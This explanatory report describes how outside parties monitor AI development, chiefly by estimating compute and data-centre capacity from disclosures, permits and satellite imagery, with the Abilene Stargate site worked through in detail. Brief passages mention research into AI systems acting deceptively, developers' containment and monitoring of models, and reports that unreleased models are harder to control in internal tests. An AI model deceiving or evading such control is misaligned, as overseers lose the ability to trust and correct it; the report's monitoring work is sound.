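# How outsiders monitor AI development: methods, reliability and shared standards

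## What outside monitoring is, and what it has to work with

In external monitoring of AI development, a party that does not control an AI company repeatedly observes what the company builds, what its systems can do and how people use them. These monitors include governments, research groups, newspapers, investors and rival firms. A monitor might start by asking how much computing power OpenAI has and what its unreleased model can do.

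A language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computing work that sets the weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a huge body of writing and code. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the attempts that score well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Training and inference both need specialised chips, and "compute" means both the work these chips do and their capacity to do it.

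*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the non-profit research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and the unit converts a mix of chips into the number of H100s with the same peak performance. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), one of Google's TPUv7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

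Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the power capacity of its fleet, which OpenAI has disclosed as roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI sampled values for the uncertain inputs many times and reported the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. It acknowledges that the inputs involve some guesswork. Power grew about ninefold over the two years and estimated compute about seventeenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

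The estimate is therefore only as accurate as OpenAI's own number. Analysts can check part of that number by looking at data centres, whose massive chillers show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how to combine such images with permits to estimate a site's capacity. But OpenAI owns very little of its hardware and rents the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and satellite images do not show whose work is running in a data centre. Google DeepMind's parent, by contrast, owns an enormous amount of hardware, but outsiders do not know how Google divides it between the lab, cloud customers and everything else. The top of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is therefore two and a half times the bottom. More data would not fully remove the uncertainty, because nobody has clearly separated "frontier" AI work from the rest, as Epoch AI's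 *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes.

Outsiders have far less evidence about an unreleased model. The outside of a building doesn't show what the model can do, so they rely on what the developer publishes and what its staff tell them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published an unusual amount of information in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

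Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) worked out the trend for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Across 13 models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. Their chart also shows an internal model, which they left out of the fit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that internal model.

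An outsider can conclude that OpenAI has a model that predicts text better than the ones it sells. But perplexity is a poor guide to whether that model could, for example, break into a bank's network. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same, although the later model improved greatly through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code. They also cannot easily compare companies, which split text into pieces differently and train on different data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded in December with the equivalent curve for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and remarked that labs seldom share such data.

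### Measuring once and monitoring

The case for systematic monitoring goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Clark of Anthropic. They argued that governments were learning about AI too slowly because they relied on occasional meetings of experts, while the field was constantly producing usable data, including benchmark scores, papers, datasets and figures on computing costs. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to collect and combine this data.

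Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as putting measurement into practice over time. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST evaluated more than a hundred systems. Both audits assessed systems at a single point in time. Because companies keep changing their systems, such results go out of date, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to be produced continuously.

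They wrote that governments should look at what is commercially available and seek no more corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect, though they left room for confidential exchanges about security threats. Two years later, that level of access looked inadequate. OpenAI had published its technical report on GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training compute or how the company had built the dataset. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British study, adopted the distinction between measurement and monitoring and added that measurements should come in a common format. It also recommended much more access than they had. The UK government should obtain commercially sensitive information, by law if necessary, and ask developers to say when they begin large training runs. The study's reasoning is hard to fault. It noted that Epoch AI's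 database of models depends on what developers publish and will miss models they have not released. Monitoring limited to what a customer can see would miss them too.

Some of the infrastructure for outside monitoring now exists. By 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). Epoch AI has expanded its tracking from models to chips and data centres.

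### Who monitors, and what for

Companies also use the word "monitoring" for watching their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containing models in closed environments during research, watching their behaviour closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release. A developer doing this can read its own logs and stop a system that misbehaves. An outside monitor can usually do neither and, unlike the developer, also has to check whether the developer's account is true. A few outsiders work from within a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that examine OpenAI's models and safeguards this way, with access that the company grants.

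Monitors look for different things depending on how they will use what they find. A regulator has to decide whether a company has obeyed a rule, so it needs evidence that will survive a challenge from the company's lawyers. It may have powers of inspection and audit to get that evidence. Government AI institutes mostly test models and give technical advice to the rest of government. Intelligence services focus on foreign programmes. Unlike researchers, journalists or investors, they may have legal authority to intercept communications, but they can rarely show the public how they know something.

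Non-profit researchers have no such powers and make up for it by publishing their methods, so that others can find the mistakes. They need nobody's permission. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes searching public data for cases of AI systems acting deceptively, and stresses that this work requires no classified information and no partnership with an AI company. Journalists can reach people who would never speak to a regulator, and they work to a deadline.

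Investors mainly want to know whether a company can serve its customers and outgrow its rivals, and they sometimes receive documents that the public does not. In April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI sent its investors a memo that put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was acting as a monitor of a competitor, and it had a strong incentive to make the gap look wide. Its figure for Anthropic may still be right. An investor comparing the two companies might be content with a rough ratio, but a regulator who needed an absolute figure for Anthropic would want a second source.

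### From chips to effects

AI development begins with inputs, followed by training, use inside the company, release, and public use and its effects. Outsiders see the two ends of this sequence much better than the middle.

The inputs to AI development are chips, electricity, data and skilled staff. Buildings and power connections take a long time to build, so permits and satellite images can reveal capacity before any model is trained on it. Whittlestone and Clark expected inputs to sometimes give earlier warning than test results or deployed products. Company accounts show capital spending after the money is spent, and job advertisements give some indication of plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes spending plans and hiring among the signals a monitoring system should combine. Training data is harder to observe from outside, since developers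 may never describe it.

Total compute is also limited evidence about the next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer may therefore double its compute to serve more users or run more experiments, without training a larger model.

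Outsiders cannot observe training directly. A building's power draw can suggest that its chips are busy, but not which model they are training. Outsiders often learn of a training run when the product is released, which may be months after the run ended, and they may never learn how large the run was.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, before release or without any release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the most visible deployments are those to external users. It suggests research into secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities stay aware of internal uses above a regulatory threshold. Without such infrastructure, outsiders rely on people with inside knowledge. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published a report based on more than two dozen people who knew of the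 discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which retells the report, employees said that the companies' next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, that they are harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never reach the public. The companies confirmed particular safety measures and delays but did not announce a general halt to releases.

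Outsiders occasionally see a model's work before the model is released. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of a research version of Anthropic's Claude. It also reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop software and libraries for checking proofs by machine, say they have verified the proof. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. A successful check is strong evidence that one result is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the work was Alpöge's or what else the model can do.

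Outsiders can test a model within a day of its release. Most leading developers offer their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the host's machines and receive answers. The customer can test the model but never holds its weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, examine its internals or alter it. Outsiders can run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, on either kind of model. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the standard warning that a model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, in which case the score will not carry over to new tasks. A few government institutes can test some models before release.

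Stein and colleagues describe how information about a model's use is spread across several companies. When someone practises a language with Duolingo Max, which is built on GPT-4, both Duolingo and the company hosting the model receive the usage data. Governments and the public get surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's on how businesses use AI, and whatever totals the companies release. These sources lack detail and arrive after the fact. Use of open-weight models can be even harder to track, because people may run them on their own machines, where no large host collects usage data.

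Effects are the last to appear and the hardest to attribute. Some appear quickly, and *Scheming in the wild* argues that public data could yield signs of an incident within minutes, but changes in employment or income take far longer to show in statistics. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, depends on news stories and user reports, and the Ada Lovelace Institute expects it to overrepresent spectacular failures relative to small ones that happen constantly. Monitors must also connect a harm to a particular system, which Stein and colleagues illustrate with job applications. If many employers screen applications with the same few AI systems, the same bias could count against the same people everywhere. To show this, a monitor would need both the hiring results and a record of which employers used which system, and the companies hold that record.

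### Open, technical and human sources

Outside monitors get their evidence from three kinds of sources. Open sources are materials anyone may lawfully obtain, such as permits, company filings, research papers, news and commercial satellite images. Technical sources are measurements of physical or digital traces, such as heat, power draw, network traffic and a model's answers in tests. Human sources are people who know something first-hand and share it, openly or in confidence.

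The categories overlap. A satellite image that anyone can buy is both an open source and a technical measurement. In practice, the important difference is how each kind fails. Open sources are cheap and other people can check them, but many originate with the developer, which chooses what to publish. Technical measurements are harder to distort, but they often capture something close to what the monitor wants rather than the thing itself, such as electrical power instead of compute, or text prediction instead of ability. For this reason, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), although it makes the case for open-source work, argues that serious monitoring cannot rely on open sources alone. It would add intercepted communications between AI agents, satellite tracking of large computing clusters, and data on energy flows and financial anomalies, much of which only governments can obtain.

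People can describe AI development directly, including unreleased models, and can do so early. But they have loyalties and grievances, and may know only their own part of the company. Readers have to check the source of each claim separately, as reporting on an OpenAI memo to investors shows. The journalist Kim saw the memo and, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes its statement that OpenAI had identified over 8 gigawatts of capacity and was planning for 30 by 2030. Kim's claim that OpenAI has a further 14 gigawatts in view rests on one unnamed person.

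## Estimating the computing power of a data centre

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, which its cooling equipment must remove. To estimate computing power from outside, Epoch AI infers how much power the computers can draw from the cooling equipment, the number of chips from the power, and how much computing they can do from the chips. Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, said the team wants the power figure first but often has little direct information about it.

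Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the procedure. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because the companies involved have published enough about it for an outsider to check most steps of the estimate against other evidence, which is rarely possible. Stargate is the $500 billion data-centre programme of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investor SoftBank. The infrastructure company Crusoe has built eight buildings at Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

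### Finding the site and dating its buildings

Epoch AI learns of most sites from announcements, news, other databases and social media, and has located an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Sometimes it knows only the county at first. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and identified the buildings there by matching them to an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

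Analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together, since a large pale roof could equally belong to a warehouse. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row alongside. The substation is where the site takes power from the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside its own building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that the same is true in the United Arab Emirates, and adds that a substation next to a data centre may serve somebody else.

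Analysts need both low- and high-resolution satellite images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to see land being cleared and roofs being added. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimetres per pixel or better, and recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024. In an image from 26 September 2025, cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2. Oracle had begun delivering racks of chips in June, and Epoch AI thought three months was enough time to install 50,000 chips, so it counted Building 1 as fully operational from the day of the image. For Building 2, it used the completion date in a Texas regulatory filing, 24 December,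 which agreed with the next image.

A data centre building can look finished for weeks before its computers are running. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, and on 17 April Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts (MW) were operational at the site, which is about two buildings' worth. Epoch AI now dates the start of operations in Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May. By that dating, its April figure was twice the capacity in operation. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, came closer. It put Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, above 1 gigawatt in March and at five times Abilene's capacity, which implies about 200 MW for Abilene.

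The evidence for the last two buildings is thinner. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight, with 618 MW, and gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that these two became operational on 1 November, because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 opened seven months later, in April. With the revised opening date of 23 May, the same method gives late November. A quarter of the site's "current" 824 MW was therefore closer to a forecast than an observation when Epoch AI updated the entry on 1 November.

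Epoch AI's earlier forecast had already proved optimistic. In November 2025 it expected the Abilene data centre to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in July 2026. Reaching that level takes seven buildings, and Oracle had delivered only six by September.

### Reading permits and company statements

Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute, so a company normally needs an air-quality permit to install them. The application lists the machines and their capacity, and often includes blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at peak demand, so the generators' combined capacity can indicate how much power the site uses at its peak. But Epoch AI warns that, increasingly, the largest AI sites have much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

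Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* describes a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene with a 350 MW gas plant, which is intended as backup in the long run. An analyst who used the plant's capacity as an estimate of the campus's load would have been about 70% too low.

Estimates based on images of the turbines can also be wrong. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* multiplied ten turbines by the 36.8 MW output of one General Electric model and got 368 MW. Cleanview found 360 MW in the permit documents, but only five of the turbines were that model, and the rest came from another manufacturer. The totals are close because the two manufacturers' turbines happen to have similar outputs.

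Company statements can supply figures that images don't show. Crusoe reported that each building was designed for up to 50,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, and that 206 MW would come online in 2025, when it expected to open the first two buildings. These are design figures, and the chip count is a maximum. Plans also change after construction starts. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of the neighbouring site.

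### The formulas

Where nobody has published a power figure, Epoch AI starts from the cooling. It collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The chillers at Abilene, for instance, have 24 fans each. The analysts count the units and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

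Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most that the computers and their network can draw, and facility power is the most that the whole site can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for the heat from lighting and power supplies that the cooling system has to remove in addition to the computers' heat. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a site uses over some period divided by the energy its computers use. Epoch AI instead divides facility power by IT power. This ratio, which it calls peak PUE, is a little higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

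The next two formulas connect power with chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

A server contains ordinary processors, memory and networking as well as AI chips. Server overhead is the ratio of the whole server's power to that of its AI chips alone. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The chip count then gives the computing capacity:

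H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most leading developers use for training.

If the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can distort the estimate more than miscounting a row of fans. Epoch AI expects the Microsoft site next to Abilene to use NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips and to get 1.48 million H100-equivalents from 672 MW of IT power. That is nearly 1.8 times as much computing power per megawatt as Abilene, which gets 1.02 million from 824 MW.

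### One building at Abilene

Epoch AI puts the facility power of each Abilene building at 147 MW. With the default peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 MW for the computers.

Crusoe's chips come in GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 each. HPE, which sells the rack, gives its power consumption as 132 kilowatts, or 1.83 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 2.09 kilowatts per chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists 1,200 watts for the chip alone, and multiplying that by 1.74, Epoch AI's combined overhead for this type of server, also gives 2.09 kilowatts.

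NVIDIA advertises a speed of 720 petaFLOPS for the rack in 8-bit format, which is 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of a model's weights are zero. Developers rarely train this way, so Epoch AI halves the figure, and SemiAnalysis likewise lists 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. The 3.958 × 10¹⁵ on NVIDIA's product page for the H100 also assumes sparsity, and the value without it is half as large, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet. One GB200 chip therefore counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

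| Step | Calculation | Result for one building |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Epoch AI's chosen value | 147 MW |
| IT power | 147 MW ÷ 1.4 | 105 MW |
| Power per chip | 132 kW ÷ 72 × 1.14 | 2.09 kW |
| Chips | 105 MW ÷ 2.09 kW | about 50,200 |
| H100-equivalents | 50,200 × 5 ÷ 1.979 | about 127,000 |

Epoch AI lists 127,000 H100-equivalents and 103 MW of IT power for the first building. For all eight buildings, it lists 1.019 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.015 million in this calculation. The small gap in power comes from the inputs. Half of Crusoe's 206 MW is 103 MW, and 50,000 chips need about 103 MW if a rack draws 130 kW, the midpoint of the 125 to 135 kW range in a data sheet from Supermicro (2025), another server maker. Another version of the entry, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), lists 421 MW for four buildings, or about 105 MW each.

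This agreement confirms the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence that each building contains 50,000 chips. Epoch AI took that number from Crusoe, which also published the power figures. If Crusoe had installed only 40,000 chips in a building designed for 50,000, the cooling units outside would look the same.

It is easy to make mistakes in this chain of calculations. Crusoe (2025) announced that each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, this means 50,000 racks, which would need 6.6 gigawatts per building. NVIDIA also sells a "GB200 superchip" containing two AI chips. If Crusoe meant superchips, each building would hold 100,000 chips and draw about 209 MW, but Crusoe gave 206 MW for two buildings. Only 50,000 single chips per building would be consistent with that figure. An analyst who halves the H100's advertised speed but forgets to halve the GB200's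 will double the estimate. Crusoe's PUE of 1.2 to 1.3 can also mislead, because it is an average. Dividing 147 MW by 1.25 would add about 6,000 chips that probably do not exist.

Epoch AI compared six sources for Abilene's power before choosing 147 MW as its starting value. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others were results from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than the middle of the range, which is about 165 MW.

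Public documents suggest that the lower part of the range deserves more trust. Crusoe's 1.2 gigawatts divided among eight buildings is 150 MW each, and the two substations, of 200 MW and 1 gigawatt, also total 1.2 gigawatts. An estimate based on 50,000 chips gives 146 MW, and Epoch AI trusts estimates based on chip numbers more than those based on cooling. The gas plant would imply a higher figure, about 180 MW per building, if Crusoe had sized it for the first two buildings alone. But a plant's capacity can exceed what the buildings need, because engineers may add spare turbines or plan for later buildings.

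### How large the errors are

A Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allowed an unusually direct test of the cooling model. Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, so the capacity would be 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

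Epoch AI has found a true cooling capacity for only two sites, and calls its estimates near-perfect in both. These two comparisons don't test the later steps from cooling to computers and chips. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as an IT power estimate based on a known number of chips, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. For a new site, it is more useful to know that about 80% of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If cooling were the only evidence for an Abilene building, an estimate of 103 MW would imply a range of 74 to 144 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value lay outside it. This is precise enough to distinguish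 a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, but not to rank two companies whose largest sites differ by a fifth.

Examining images more closely cannot remove all of the error. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's value, depending on how the operator runs it, and photographs do not show fan speed. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which has both cooling towers and chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published expected capacity was 300 MW.

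Misidentifying the equipment is worse. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts. The units were air-cooled condensers, which don't use evaporation and so remove much less heat for a given fan size. The analysts knew something was wrong because the figure was unrealistic for a building that size. An overestimate of 50% might have looked reasonable and gone into the database.

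Epoch AI leaves Amazon's standard data centres out of its cooling model because they have no obvious fans outside. These buildings can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, so Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence. It expects the design to become less workable as companies pack more power into each building.

Epoch AI's cost estimates cannot help check these figures, because Epoch calculates them by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt. This gives about $31 billion for Abilene, and any error in the power estimate causes a proportional error in the cost.

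### Checking companies against pictures

Satellite imagery works best for checking a company's specific claims about something outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end.

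That image was eighteen days old when the press release came out, so it is not quite conclusive on its own. Later images cast more doubt on the release, because they show work on the foundation layers continuing in May and June and the metal frame only nearing completion in late August. The Federation accepts that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it considers the release optimistic or strategically timed. Khazna had originally promised to open in the third quarter of 2025. By April it had moved the initial phase to December 2026, which the Federation found much more realistic. A monitor could have learned about the delay from Khazna itself, but not how far behind the steelwork was.

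According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 in spring 2025. The Federation calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines. The aerial photographs that revealed the problem came from a flight commissioned for the purpose, though a satellite could have revealed it too. A turbine count is much better evidence for a regulator than an estimate of computing power, because it doesn't require a model of cooling or chips.

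The Federation also estimated the electrical supply at Colossus from the size of a substation. The local utility had labelled one substation on the site as 150 MW. A newer one looked about as large, so the Federation inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's announcement of another 150 MW supported this. However, the first substation was delivering only 142 MW. Equipment visible from above shows roughly how much power a site could draw, but the actual draw may be lower.

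Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had raised this kind of doubt in late 2024, arguing that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to extract from them. The Federation concedes that optical satellite images cannot show chips, but replies that they can still verify construction independently and support broad estimates of capacity. The Federation's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and so is not a neutral party.

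The Abilene case supports much of Heim and Pilz's criticism. Monitors got the number and type of chips from Crusoe and used Oracle's statements to determine which buildings were running. They used the images to date the construction and to check that the buildings and their equipment existed. At Omaha, however, the images gave a good figure for cooling capacity without information from the company. Heim and Pilz are right that images alone will not give a reliable count of chips, but monitors usually have other sources too.

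Better thermal sensors may help outsiders tell whether a finished data centre is running. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones for this purpose. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that records heat at up to 3.5 metres per pixel. The Federation expects this resolution to be sharp enough to show useful signs of heat from individual buildings, but it proposes this as future research and has not tested it on a data centre.

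### From capacity to training compute

Capacity is a rate of work. To estimate the total work in a training run, an analyst also needs to know how many of the chips took part, for how long, and how efficiently:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

FLOP are individual arithmetic operations. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and one another.

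If the developer describes the model, there is a second way to reach the total:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes. To make its prediction, the model does one multiplication and one addition per token for each parameter in use. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

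Few developers publish enough to try both. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did so in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes an open-weight model that is now old but still useful as an example. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the answer 18 times too large.

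The hardware method starts from DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 8-bit peak speed, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 54 days. The two methods agree only if utilisation was about 17%.

DeepSeek's utilisation was about 35% when measured against the chips' 16-bit peak, as analysts often do. It looks low against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, but DeepSeek mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also against the 16-bit peak, so DeepSeek's numbers are plausible. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed a typical 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the run's total computation by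 a factor of 2.3.

For an unreleased or closed model, outsiders usually don't know the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the length of the run or how many chips were assigned to it. They can then estimate only an upper limit from the capacity of the data centre. Epoch AI puts the whole Abilene site at 1.019 million H100-equivalents, which could in principle supply DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours in under three hours. Running for 90 days at 17% utilisation, the site could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 800 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. In practice, OpenAI may use only part of the site for a training run, or spread the run over several sites.

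In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, released in February, even though the company's power capacity roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had found it could gain more by giving a smaller model more training after pretraining than by pretraining a larger model. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Epoch AI's judgement is also an inference. However, it draws on evidence about how OpenAI trains its models, which nobody could have obtained by measuring its data centres.

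## Counting chips and looking for undeclared sites

Analysts measuring the Abilene data centre already knew where to look, but a monitor may have to search a whole country to find a data centre that nobody has announced. Finding nothing proves little, because the monitor may have missed the site. Monitors therefore often begin by estimating how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, assigning them to owners, and subtracting the chips in data centres they have already located.

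### The gap between chips sold and chips located

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It calculates this share by comparing the combined capacity of those sites with its separate estimate of the computing power of all AI chips sold. The chips it has not located could therefore make up 21% to 70% of the total.

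*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) made a similar comparison for an earlier dataset of more than 500 systems and estimated its coverage at 10–20%. Coverage has probably improved since then, although the two datasets have different rules for what to include.

The missing half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI's database covers only some sites. Most of those are in the United States, and with some exceptions they started operating in 2024 or later. Epoch AI's analysts focus on the largest sites and acknowledge that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. A company that put 3,000 chips in an older building in Frankfurt might be missing from the database without having concealed anything.

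Some of the chips are also not in use yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that delivered chips can take more time to install and bring online. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. If installation takes three months, a monitor who compared installed chips with sold chips would find about a fifth of the computing power missing, even if every missing chip was on its way to a known site.

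Bookkeeping mistakes in chip counts can be as large as the capacity of the biggest data centres. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%, which is roughly the capacity Epoch AI estimates for the whole Abilene site. Accounts with errors of this size can neither confirm nor rule out a secret data centre.

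### Where the chip counts come from

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, though Nvidia has disclosed more than the others. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the numbers for five designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

For AMD, You and colleagues divide revenue by price. AMD reports a single figure for its data-centre business, which includes ordinary processors, but it has said that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. They assume a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip that year. If AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would mean 333,000 to 500,000 chips. In practice, they also have to guess how sales were divided among several models, since AMD doesn't publish the split.

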